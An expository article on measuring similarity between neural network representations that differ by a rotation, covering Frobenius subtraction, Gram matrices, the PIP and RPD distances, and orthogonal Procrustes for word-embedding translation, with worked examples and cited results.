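# Comparing learned representations when they differ by a rotation: Procrustes, CCA, CKA and inner product distances

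## Representation matrices and why subtracting them misleads

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. Two networks that do the same task, or two training runs of one network, can encode nearly the same information in numbers that look completely different, so researchers have devised measures of how similar two sets of representations are. The pairwise inner product distance, orthogonal Procrustes, canonical correlation analysis and centred kernel alignment are among the best known. All four start from representation matrices.

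A representation matrix X records the activity of the p neurons in one layer of a network on n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The number of columns, p, is the *width*. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines the matrix this way and treats a similarity measure as a rule that takes two such matrices, made from the same inputs, and returns one number. A table of word vectors also fits this definition, with a row for each word and a column for each embedding dimension.

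People compare learned representations for both scientific and commercial reasons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) ask whether networks that differ only in their seed (the random starting point of training) learn similar representations, and whether the layers of one architecture correspond to the layers of another. Neuroscientists had already made similar comparisons between brain areas, individuals and species, and between brains and networks. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) describe the commercial reasons. A company may retrain its recommender system on fresh data and find that programs that read the old vectors can't use the new ones, or it may upgrade the model that encodes search queries while the documents keep their old vectors.

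The obvious way to compare two tables is to subtract one from the other and measure the size of the difference, usually with the *Frobenius norm* ‖·‖, the square root of the sum of squared entries. An example with four inputs and two neurons shows how this can mislead.

### A copy that looks further away than a distortion

| Input | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
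| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −2) |

When plotted, the rows of X form a cross with a long horizontal arm and a short vertical one. Y is the same cross rotated by 90 degrees. Z is X with its first column halved and its second doubled, so the horizontal arm is now the shorter one.

Subtracting Y from X leaves the rows (2, −2), (−2, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose squared entries add up to 20, so the raw distance ‖X − Y‖ is √20 ≈ 4.47. Subtracting Z from X leaves a single 1 or −1 in each row, so ‖X − Z‖ = 2. By this measure, the distorted table Z is less than half as far from X as the perfect copy Y is.

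Yet the relations among the inputs are the same in X and Y. Inputs 1 and 2 lie 4 apart in both, and inputs 3 and 4 lie 2 apart. In Z those two distances are swapped. Someone using the tables to find which inputs a network represents similarly would get the same answer from X and Y but a different one from Z.

Comparing single rows is misleading too. Input 1 is (2, 0) in X and (0, 2) in Y. These vectors are at right angles, which would normally suggest that they have nothing in common. *Word Embeddings* (2020) points out that the Euclidean distance and cosine between the vectors that two training runs give to the same word are meaningless, because each run has its own random orientation.

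### What a rotation keeps

A *rotation*, here and in most of this literature, is multiplication by a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The term is slightly loose because this condition also allows reflections. Mathematicians call such matrices "orthogonal", or "unitary" when the entries may be complex numbers, and some papers use "unitary" even for real-valued embeddings. In the example, Y = XQ, where Q has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

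What survives a rotation is easiest to see in the *Gram matrix* XXᵀ, the n by n table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of input i with input j. Rotating X gives

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

because QQᵀ = I as well. So every inner product between inputs stays as it was. Distances follow at once. If G is the Gram matrix, the squared distance between inputs i and j is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ, which contains nothing that a rotation can alter. Angles depend on inner products and lengths alone, so they survive too.

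Any quantity that depends on particular columns can change under an orthogonal transformation. Yin (2018), in *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings*, gives a small example. The largest single-coordinate difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, but it becomes √2 after a suitable orthogonal transformation of both vectors, although the Euclidean distance between them is unchanged.

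The *singular values* of X, which also recur in this subject, measure how far the cloud of rows extends along each of its principal directions. Any X factors as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ carries the singular values on its diagonal. Then XQ = UΣ(QᵀV)ᵀ has the same Σ, so multiplying by Q leaves the singular values unchanged. In the example, X has singular values √8 = 2.83 and √2 = 1.41. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, here √10 = 3.16. The *spectral norm* is the largest singular value, 2.83, and the *nuclear norm* is the sum of the singular values, 4.24.

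All three norms are called "unitarily invariant", but a distance built from one of them can still change when only one of the two matrices is rotated. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) defines a unitarily invariant norm as one that satisfies ‖UᵀAV‖ = ‖A‖ for any matrix A and any square orthogonal U and V. Substituting X − Y for A gives ‖XQ − YQ‖ = ‖X − Y‖, so rotating both matrices by the same Q leaves the distance unchanged. The definition doesn't guarantee this when only one matrix is rotated, which is the relevant case for two separately trained networks because nothing forces their representations to rotate together.

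How badly it lapses can be worked out. For a table and its rotated copy,

‖X − XQ‖² = 2‖X‖² − 2 tr(XᵀXQ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example a turn through an angle θ gives a distance of √(20(1 − cos θ)). It passes 2, the distance to the distorted Z, at about 37 degrees, and reaches 6.32 at a half-turn. The number measures the angle and nothing else. With many columns and a random Q the trace averages zero, which leaves a typical distance of √2 ‖X‖. An unrelated table of the same size, with entries that average zero, typically lies at that distance too. In a wide layer, then, subtraction can fail to separate a perfect copy from noise.

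Comparing the norms of the two tables separately doesn't solve the problem. X, Y and Z all have singular values 2.83 and 1.41, so every unitarily invariant norm gives them the same size, even though Z contains Y's cross with the inputs attached to the wrong arms. These norms ignore rotations on the left of the matrix as well as on the right, and a rotation on the left mixes the rows, which correspond to inputs. A useful comparison has to ignore rotations of the columns while keeping each row matched to its input.

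*Centring* a table means subtracting from each column its own mean. This removes any constant offset between two networks' vectors, so X and X + 1bᵀ become the same table, where 1 is a column of ones and bᵀ is the offset. Centring preserves the distances between inputs but changes their inner products and angles, so a score on centred tables can differ from the score on raw ones. The columns of X, Y and Z already have mean zero. If one layer has 512 neurons and another has 768, X − Y is undefined. Klabunde and colleagues list two common repairs, padding the narrower table with columns of zeros or reducing the wider one to its principal components. Either makes the subtraction possible, but neither gives a reason to match column 1 of one network with column 1 of the other. Gram matrices avoid the width problem because they are n by n however many neurons a layer has.

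### Where the rotations come from

This matters in practice because training does not give many networks a common orientation. Maystre and colleagues observe that the loss functions behind embedding models usually depend only on distances or inner products between the vectors. Rotating the whole space leaves such a loss unchanged, so training does not favor one orientation over another. In *Minimum-Distortion Embedding*, Agrawal, Ali and Boyd (2021) state that for a broad class of embedding problems, if X is optimal, then so is XQ for every orthogonal Q.

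Recent evidence suggests that separately learned representations often differ by little more than a rotation. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compared independently trained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families, which place images and captions in a shared space. After centring, a single orthogonal map carried one model's image vectors close to the other's. The same map, fitted without any text, also aligned the caption vectors, which would not be expected if it matched the images only because the fit was flexible. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports a similar result for pairs of separately learned spaces, such as one for radiographs and one for the written reports on them. A fitted rotation translated between the two, and an unconstrained linear map, which can also stretch the space, did at most marginally better.

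These are approximate results about embeddings. For the hidden layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, there is an exact one. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, start from the fact that many transformers pass a table of activations from block to block and apply a step called RMSNorm in between, which divides each row by its length. Rotation does not change a row's length, so it makes no difference whether one rotates before or after this step. Now edit the weights:

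1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which produces the first table, by Q.
2. Multiply the input weights of every block by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation on the way in.
3. Multiply the output weights of every block by Q (and rotate its output bias to match), which restores the rotation on the way out.
4. Multiply the final layer, which produces the predictions, by Qᵀ.

Every table passed between blocks is now XQ instead of X, and the predictions are the same for every input. Some transformers use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts each row's mean. These models allow only rotations that leave the all-ones direction in place, unless one first folds the mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights, as Ashkboos and colleagues do.

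In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) applied such edits to five small language models, with five rotations each. The models produced the same text as before when they always chose the most likely next token, and the relative error in their output scores stayed below 10⁻⁴. Karasan then estimated how many components of the hidden states are significant by shuffling each column separately and comparing the result with the original. This estimate depends on the columns, and in the median comparison the rotation changed it for 79 per cent of the text passages. The rotation also reversed 26 per cent of the verdicts, based on this count, about whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Scores built from inner products moved by less than 10⁻⁷. Since each rotated model computed the same function as the original, the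 changed verdicts can only have come from the choice of coordinates.

Plain subtraction is sound in some cases. Agrawal and colleagues accept the mean-square difference when some of the vectors have fixed positions from the outset, because those vectors determine the orientation. A model and a further-trained version of it also start from the same coordinates and may keep them. For such a pair, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) correlates each column with the same-numbered column before allowing a rotation. This order is sensible because column-by-column agreement is a stronger finding than agreement after a rotation.

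### Choosing what to ignore

A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying it to only one of the two matrices leaves the score unchanged. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) states that the set of transformations we choose to ignore reflects an assumption about which ones preserve meaningful content. The usual sets are nested, with each larger set containing the smaller ones.

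| Transformation ignored | Form | What it keeps between inputs | Is Y a copy of X? | Is Z a copy of X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering of columns (permutation) | XP | distances and angles | no | no |
| Rotation | XQ | distances and angles | yes | no |
| Rotation and overall scaling | aXQ, with a > 0 | angles and ratios of distances | yes | no |
| Any invertible linear map | XA | neither, in general | yes | yes |

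Permutation is the least controversial transformation to ignore, because the numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. In the example, swapping the columns of X still leaves it 2.83 from Y, further than the distance of 2 between X and Z, because the quarter-turn also flips a sign. If any invertible linear map is allowed, Z becomes a copy of X, since halving one column and doubling the other is invertible.

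Kornblith and colleagues show that a measure unaffected by rotation and by the scale of each individual column is also unaffected by every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix factorises as UΣVᵀ, which is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Such a measure therefore can't be a compromise between invariance to rotation with overall scaling and invariance to all invertible maps. They favour rotation with overall scaling, although earlier work had argued for all invertible maps.

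There are two main ways to make a measure ignore rotation. The first is to search over all orthogonal matrices Q for the one that brings the two representation matrices closest, then measure the remaining difference. Orthogonal Procrustes does this, and canonical correlation analysis does something similar but allows any invertible map. The second is to compare quantities that no rotation can change, especially Gram matrices. The pairwise inner product distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between two Gram matrices, and centred kernel alignment is a normalised inner product of two centred ones. Chen and colleagues discuss both approaches for the related problem of comparing two subspaces, where "global rotational ambiguity" can make ‖U − U*‖ non-zero even if U and U* describe the same subspace.

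Alignment by rotation and comparison of inner products agree exactly on what counts as a perfect copy. As Karasan notes, for tables of equal width, XXᵀ = YYᵀ if and only if Y = XQ for some rotation Q. The agreement is looser for near-copies. Chen and colleagues state that the two distances are within a factor of √2 of each other if the columns of each table are perpendicular and of unit length, but representation matrices seldom have such columns. Maystre and colleagues prove that, in general, if ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ is at most ε, then some rotation brings X to within (2p)^¼ √ε of Y, and they construct a case that reaches this limit. The factor (2p)^¼ grows slowly with the width p and is about 6.3 at p = 768. The square root matters more when ε is small, since reducing ε a hundredfold lowers the bound on the alignment error only tenfold.

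## Two runs of one word embedding: the pairwise inner product distance

The pairwise inner product distance comes from research on word embeddings, which are tables that give each word, or other unit of text, a vector learned from the contexts in which it appears. Yin used Word2Vec to train embeddings of single characters twice, with identical settings, on Text8, a benchmark corpus of Wikipedia text. Yin then plotted each table in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. The plots looked different at first, but one was roughly a rotated copy of the other. Yin took this as a real case in which subtracting one table from the other gives a misleading measure of how much they differ.

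The plots are weaker evidence than they look. t-SNE uses only the distances between the rows of a table, so rotating the table doesn't change t-SNE's input. t-SNE also starts from a random layout, so two plots of the same table can come out at different angles. We therefore can't infer the angle between the embeddings from the angle between Yin's plots. The useful evidence is that characters have similar neighbours in both plots. If all the distances between rows were the same in both tables, the tables would be identical up to a rotation and a shift, but t-SNE plots can't establish this because t-SNE distorts long distances.

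For *Word Embeddings*, Lucas Rettenmeier trained 300-dimensional Word2Vec embeddings 128 times on shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia. The cosine between "cat" and "dog" was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782 in the first three runs. The angle between the two word vectors hardly changes, even though each run has its own orientation.

### Comparing inner products instead of coordinates

The PIP distance compares two tables through their Gram matrices:

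PIP(X, Y) = ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ = √( Σᵢⱼ (⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ − ⟨yᵢ, yⱼ⟩)² ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors for word i in the two tables. Row i of a Gram matrix locates word i relative to the other words and not relative to the axes, so one can rotate either table, or both by different amounts, without changing the distance.

In the example with four inputs, Y is a rotated copy of X, so PIP(X, Y) = 0. The Gram matrices of X and the distorted table Z differ by 3 or −3 in eight entries and agree in the other eight. The squared differences sum to 72, so PIP(X, Z) = √72 ≈ 8.49. Plain subtraction gave distances from X of 2 for Z and 4.47 for Y, so the order is now reversed.

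Yin also sketches why two tables with a PIP distance close to zero must be nearly rotated copies of each other:

1. Write X = UDVᵀ and Y = SΛWᵀ, where D and Λ hold the singular values. Then XXᵀ = UD²Uᵀ and YYᵀ = SΛ²Sᵀ, so V and W, which carry the orientations, drop out.
2. Suppose the largest singular value of Y, λ₁, is at least as large as that of X, d₁. Apply both Gram matrices to s₁, the first column of S. YYᵀ stretches it to length λ₁², while XXᵀ can stretch it to at most d₁². The gap λ₁² − d₁² therefore can't exceed the PIP distance.
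3. If the distance is tiny, λ₁ ≈ d₁, and s₁ must lie close to the first column of U, since no other direction is stretched so far.
4. Repeating the argument for the remaining singular values gives SΛ ≈ UD, hence Y ≈ UDWᵀ = X(VWᵀ), and VWᵀ is a rotation.

The sketch assumes that the singular values are distinct. When two of them nearly coincide, the corresponding directions can mix freely and step 3 fails. Maystre and colleagues prove a bound that gives the same conclusion without this assumption.

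### Choosing the number of dimensions

*On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (Yin and Shen, 2018) uses the distance to choose how many columns an embedding should have. People often pick 300 out of habit, or train embeddings of many sizes and test each one.

Yin and Shen treat an embedding as a factorisation of a matrix M of word statistics. For skip-gram, the version of Word2Vec that predicts a word's neighbours, each entry of M is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. For GloVe, another standard method, the entries are the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. If M has the singular value decomposition UDVᵀ, the embedding consists of the first k columns of U, each multiplied by its singular value raised to a power α. Yin and Shen use α = ½ for skip-gram and GloVe, which splits the singular values evenly between the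 word and context vectors.

With unlimited text one could compute M without error. Factorising this clean matrix, of rank d, would give an ideal embedding E with d columns. Real text gives a noisy M and a trained embedding Ê with k columns, where k is at most d. The best k is the one that brings Ê closest to E in PIP distance. When α = 0, the columns of both tables are perpendicular and of unit length, and the squared distance splits exactly in two:

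‖EEᵀ − ÊÊᵀ‖² = (d − k) + 2‖ÊᵀE⊥‖².

Here the columns of E⊥ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all directions perpendicular to the columns of E. Expanding the square on the left gives d + k − 2‖ÊᵀE‖². Each of the k columns of Ê has length 1, so the squared lengths of its parts within and perpendicular to the span of E sum to 1. Adding these over all columns gives ‖ÊᵀE‖² = k − ‖ÊᵀE⊥‖², and substituting this gives the right-hand side.

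The first term, d − k, is the bias, the signal lost by keeping too few dimensions. The second is the variance, which measures how far noise has tilted the kept directions out of the true space. Adding a column lowers the bias by 1 and raises the variance by twice the fraction of the column's squared length that lies outside the true space. It therefore helps only if more than half of that squared length lies inside the true space. Later columns belong to smaller singular values, which noise disturbs more easily, so at some point the next column adds more variance than the bias it removes.

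For α above zero, Yin and Shen prove an upper bound instead of an equality. It has one term for lost signal, one for errors in the singular values and one for errors in the directions. Their method for choosing k doesn't require training any embeddings:

1. Split the corpus in half, compute M from each half, and estimate the noise from the difference.
2. Subtract a noise allowance from the observed singular values, and set any that fall below zero to zero.
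3. Simulate a clean matrix with these singular values, add noise, factorise both matrices, and compute the PIP distance for each k.
4. Choose the k with the smallest distance.

They compared the result on Text8 with the dimensions that scored best on three tests. WordSim353 and MTurk771 compare the cosines between word vectors with human ratings of how related the words are, and the Google test consists of analogy questions.

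| Method | Smallest PIP distance | Best on WordSim353 | Best on MTurk771 | Best on analogies | "5%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 129 | 56 | 102 | 220 | 67 to 218 |
| GloVe | 719 | 220 | 860 | 560 | 290 to 1,286 |

Yin and Shen describe this as agreement, since every test optimum lies within their 5 or 10 per cent interval. But these intervals are wide. A dimension falls in the 5 per cent interval if its PIP distance exceeds the minimum by at most 5 per cent of the excess for a one-dimensional embedding, which is very poor. For latent semantic analysis, an older method that factorises M directly, the 5 per cent interval at α = 1 runs from 23 to 426, so a test optimum would probably fall inside it.

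The predicted number of dimensions is within a factor of 2.3 of the optimum on each test for skip-gram, and within a factor of 3.3 for GloVe. The method correctly predicts that GloVe needs several times as many dimensions as skip-gram on this corpus. It can't be much more accurate than that, because the optima on the three tests differ by a factor of almost four. A rough prediction also reduces performance only modestly. Even with 10,000 dimensions, skip-gram kept 80 to 90 per cent of its best performance.

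A later comparison found a more noticeable loss of accuracy from choosing the dimension by PIP. In *Frequency-aware Dimension Selection for Static Word Embedding by Mixed Product Distance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained Word2Vec on a large news corpus. The dimension chosen by PIP gave a rank correlation of 0.647 with the human ratings in WordSim353, against 0.680 for the best dimension in an exhaustive search. The gap grew when they added many copies of a single sentence to the corpus, which suggests that very frequent words distort the choice. Their *mixed product distance* is the geometric mean of two normalised PIP distances, one computed as usual and one after suppressing the components that frequent words dominate. Choosing the dimension by this distance raised the correlation to 0.671 with almost the same amount of computation.

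### Putting the distance on a common scale

A PIP distance of 8.49 means little by itself, because the distance grows with the size of the vocabulary and the lengths of the vectors. *Word Embeddings* first scales every vector to length 1, so that the inner products become cosines, and then divides the distance by 2n. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals half the typical (root-mean-square) difference in cosine. For Word2Vec on the English Wikipedia, it averaged 0.00725 between runs trained on the documents in the same order. It rose to 0.01543 when Rettenmeier shuffled the documents and to 0.02883 when he resampled them, which meant the two runs were trained on not quite the same text. These averages correspond to typical cosine differences of about 0.015, 0.031 and 0.058.

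Taking the sum behind the distance one row at a time gives a score for each word. Rettenmeier found that a word's instability under shuffling hardly depended on how common the word was, but resampling the documents affected rare words more than common ones in Word2Vec and GloVe.

Zhou, Zheng and Huang (2020), in *RPD*, normalise by the Gram matrices themselves. They first divide each table by the standard deviation of its entries, then compute the *relative pairwise inner product distance*:

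RPD(X, Y) = ½ ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

Expanding the square shows what this measures. Let r be the ratio of the two Gram norms, ‖XXᵀ‖ / ‖YYᵀ‖, and let ⟨A, B⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries. Then

RPD(X, Y) = ½(r + 1/r) − ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The last fraction is centred kernel alignment without the centring. If the Gram matrices have equal norms, r = 1 and RPD equals one minus this fraction. In the example, XXᵀ and ZZᵀ both have a squared norm of 68, and ⟨XXᵀ, ZZᵀ⟩ = 32, so the uncentred alignment is 32/68 ≈ 0.47 and RPD is 0.53. Dividing by the standard deviation makes no difference here because X and Z have the same standard deviation.

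Zhou and colleagues computed RPD for a range of 300-dimensional embeddings. Unless the table states otherwise, both embeddings come from Text8.

| Pair of embeddings | RPD |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram, different seeds | 0.027 |
| GloVe, different seeds | 0.059 |
| Skip-gram, different corpora | 0.119 to 0.175 |
| Skip-gram and a direct factorisation of its matrix M | 0.511 to 0.609 |
| GloVe, different corpora | 0.686 to 0.758 |
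| Skip-gram and GloVe | 0.719 to 0.792 |
| Two unrelated random tables | 0.953 |

The three corpora were Text8, news reports and TED talks. Changing the corpus altered GloVe far more than skip-gram, while changing the seed had little effect on either. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that different seeds produce "essentially the same embeddings" is a little strong, because RPD squares the difference, which makes small discrepancies look smaller. With equal Gram norms, an RPD of 0.027 means that the Gram matrices differ by √0.054, or 23 per cent of their norm.

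The figure of 0.953 for unrelated tables comes from 5,000 simulated pairs with random normal entries. The expected value is roughly n/(n + p) for n words and p dimensions, so 0.953 at 300 dimensions corresponds to about 6,000 words, and a larger vocabulary would bring it closer to 1. The simulated values varied so little that Zhou and colleagues could reject independence for every pair of methods they tried. Embeddings trained on the same text should pass this test easily, so the result doesn't establish their suggestion that the methods share a common theory.

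### Does training leave only a rotation?

The PIP distance ignores only rotations. If two runs could differ by some other transformation without loss of quality, the distance would include a difference that training had left to chance. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, raise this problem for Yin and Shen's argument. Tests of word vectors usually depend on cosines, which are unchanged only by rotations and overall scaling, whereas the training loss is unchanged by many more transformations.

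Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as context. Call the two tables X and C. The loss depends only on the products XCᵀ, and for any invertible matrix A,

(XA)(CA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = XAA⁻¹Cᵀ = XCᵀ,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. One can therefore stretch the word vectors in any way and undo the stretch in the context vectors, and every prediction stays the same. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) makes the same observation. Since users normally keep X and discard C, they never see the compensating change. If X in the example were a trained skip-gram table, Z would be an equally good solution, yet it lies at a PIP distance of 8.49.

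At 300 dimensions, this freedom has 45,149 independent parameters, not counting rotations and overall scale. Solutions with the same loss can also perform quite differently. Carrington and colleagues searched for the stretch of each column in a Word2Vec table that would maximize its score on WordSim353, and raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.700 to 0.797. They tuned the stretch on the test itself, so the gain overstates the improvement to expect on new words.

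Something other than the loss must therefore make repeated runs agree. Yin and Shen's model assumes α = ½, which picks out one factorisation of M, up to a rotation. The training process could also explain the agreement. Suppose training follows the gradient in very small steps from vectors close to zero. Each step then changes XᵀX and CᵀC by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Since both start near zero, they remain nearly equal. If XᵀX = CᵀC and both have full rank, the only maps A that preserve this equality are rotations. In the example, suppose that both products equal the diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 2. Turning X into Z changes the entries to 2 and 8 for the word vectors but to 32 and 0.5 for the context vectors, so the two products are no longer equal.

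*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) analyses training under this balance condition and cites experiments in which ordinary gradient descent, with small steps and starting weights near zero, closely matched the theory. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how a simplified model that predicts the next word changes during training. The paper assumes starting weights that contain an arbitrary matrix with perpendicular unit columns. The loss does not depend on that matrix, so it can give each run a different orientation.

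These are idealised models, whereas Word2Vec takes larger, noisy steps. Better evidence comes from the rotation-invariant quantities, which agree between runs. An arbitrary stretch would change cosines substantially, but Rettenmeier found that they typically differed by only 0.015 when the document order stayed the same. Treating two runs as rotated copies is therefore a good approximation for skip-gram with ordinary settings. This depends on how training behaves, and a different starting scale or optimiser could weaken the approximation.

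One can also reduce or remove this freedom by design. Carrington and colleagues require the columns of X to be perpendicular and of unit length, which leaves only rotations. This requirement also changes the embedding. On WordSim353, it raised GloVe's score from 0.601 to 0.641 and lowered Word2Vec's from 0.700 to 0.645. Penalising the squared norms of both tables also leaves only rotations. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* fixes in advance as many context vectors as there are dimensions. This rules out rotations too, so subtracting one run's embedding from the other's is meaningful again.

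### Scale, offsets and changed predictions

The PIP distance can be large even between tables that differ in harmless ways. Doubling every vector multiplies the Gram matrix by four, so PIP(X, 2X) = 3√68 ≈ 24.7, almost three times the distance to Z. Adding the same vector to every row has a similar effect. Moving the whole cross in the example one unit to the right preserves all distances between inputs, but the PIP distance from the original is √80 ≈ 8.94, again further than Z. RPD corrects for overall scale but not for offsets. If all the vectors in two tables share a large common component, most inner products are large and positive, so the tables look alike however the words are arranged relative to one another. Centring both tables first avoids this.

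Long vectors also dominate the sum, because an inner product grows with the lengths of both vectors. Scaling every row to length 1 prevents this but discards the lengths. In the example, it turns X and Z into the same table, so the distance between them falls to zero.

Computing cost is less of an obstacle than it seems. A vocabulary of 400,000 words has a Gram matrix with 160 billion entries. *Word Embeddings* avoids most of the work by comparing words against a random sample of the vocabulary. With 10,000 sampled words, the ranking of Word2Vec words by instability had a correlation of 0.998 with the ranking from the full vocabulary. For the overall distance there is an exact shortcut:

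‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖² = ‖XᵀX‖² + ‖YᵀY‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖².

The matrices on the right are only as large as the widths of the tables. For X and Z the formula gives 68 + 68 − 64 = 72, as before.

The hardest test of the PIP distance is whether it predicts changes in the systems that use an embedding. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained pairs of embeddings on Wikipedia snapshots from 2017 and 2018, with 25 to 800 dimensions and 1 to 32 bits per entry. They then trained models on each embedding to judge the sentiment of sentences or find names in text, and counted how many predictions differed within each pair. The rank correlation between PIP distance and changed predictions ranged from −0.40 to 0.56, depending on the task and embedding method. When they used PIP distance to choose the more stable of two pairs, they chose wrongly up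 to 64 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Counting how many nearest neighbours each word kept gave correlations of 0.74 to 0.92.

Scale probably explains part of this failure, since the raw distance isn't comparable between embeddings of different sizes. But the distance also counts differences that don't affect a linear model's predictions. Leszczynski and colleagues note that when a linear model is fitted by least squares, its predictions depend only on the space spanned by the columns of its input table. Applying an invertible map to those columns doesn't change that space, so the model can adjust its weights to make the same predictions. They used this fact to build the *eigenspace instability measure*, whose correlations with changed predictions ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. Such a model would make identical predictions whether fitted to X or to Z, even though the PIP distance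 between them is 8.49.

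## Rotating one embedding onto another: the orthogonal Procrustes distance

The PIP distance measures how much two embeddings differ, but it doesn't provide a way to map a vector from one to the other. A historian of language may need such a mapping to measure how far a word moved between an embedding of texts from the 1900s and one of texts from the 1990s. *Orthogonal Procrustes* finds the rotation that brings one table as close as possible to the other, without stretching it. The *Procrustes distance* is the Frobenius distance between the tables after this rotation.

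*Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (Smith, Turban et al., 2017) uses such a rotation to translate words between English and Italian. It starts with existing Word2Vec embeddings of the 200,000 most common words in each language, trained on separate texts, and a dictionary of 5,000 common English words with their Italian translations. Let row i of X be the English vector for dictionary entry i, and row i of Y the Italian vector. If the two embeddings have similar shapes, the rotation that best maps the rows of X onto the rows of Y should also map the vectors of other English words close to those of their translations.

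### Finding the best rotation

We want the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966.

1. Expand the square. A rotation doesn't change the norm of X, so ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY). Only the last term depends on Q, and the best Q makes its trace as large as possible.
2. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUΣ). With R = VᵀQᵀU, this equals the sum of Rᵢᵢσᵢ, where σᵢ are the singular values.
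3. R is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values, and it reaches that sum when R = I, which means Q = UVᵀ.

The squared distance that remains is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*,

where ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The decomposition is cheap because XᵀY is only p by p, however many inputs there are. If some singular values are zero, several rotations fit equally well, but the distance is the same for all of them.

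In the running example, XᵀY has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), with singular values 8 and 2. The squared distance is therefore 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, and UVᵀ is the quarter-turn that produced Y from X. For the distorted table, XᵀZ is 4 times the identity matrix. Its nuclear norm is 8, so the squared distance is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4 and the distance is 2. This equals the raw distance ‖X − Z‖ because the best rotation is the identity.

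Anyone who takes the formula from the machine learning literature should check whether the tables store neurons as rows or columns. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, store them as rows, so their A and B are Xᵀ and Yᵀ here. Solving their minimisation problem gives a formula containing ‖ABᵀ‖*, which is ‖XᵀY‖*, but their printed formula has ‖AᵀB‖*, which is ‖XYᵀ‖*. In the example, ‖XYᵀ‖* and ‖XZᵀ‖* are both 8, so the printed formula gives a squared distance of 4 to both the perfect copy and the distortion. The error is easy to miss because the distance from a table to itself is still zero.

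### Translating English into Italian

Smith and colleagues tested their rotation on 1,500 words, drawn equally from five frequency bands. The table gives the share of words whose top-ranked candidate was a correct translation.

| Map | English to Italian | Italian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained linear map | 33.8% | 24.9% |
| CCA | 36.1% | 31.0% |
| Rotation | 36.9% | 32.2% |
| Rotation with improved retrieval | 43.1% | 38.0% |

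The improved retrieval corrects for "hubs", vectors that are the nearest neighbour of many words, and drops the directions in which the two languages agree least. English-to-Italian accuracy with this method was 69 per cent for the 5,000 most common English words and 20 per cent for the rarest band.

A rotation is a special case of a linear map, so the unconstrained map must fit the dictionary at least as well as the rotation does. It did worse on new words because it also fitted noise. The difference grew much larger when Smith and colleagues replaced the dictionary with the 47,074 strings that appear in both vocabularies, such as "London" and "DNA". From English to Italian, the unconstrained map fell to 1 per cent and CCA reached 29 per cent, while the rotation with improved retrieval still reached 40 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since only the rotation had the improved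 retrieval. The improved retrieval had added six points with the proper dictionary, so it might explain a good part of the rotation's lead over CCA, but hardly its lead over the unconstrained map.

Smith and colleagues also offer a proof that the map should be orthogonal. Suppose W maps English vectors to Italian ones. If the inner product that scores a pair of words must be the same in both directions, the map back must be Wᵀ. If a round trip must also return each word to its starting point, WWᵀ = I. The proof depends mainly on the first condition, because any invertible map allows a perfect round trip through its inverse. The experiments are therefore a better reason than the proof to prefer a rotation. Smith and colleagues note that Artetxe and colleagues had independently proposed the same procedure in 2016.

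### Distant languages

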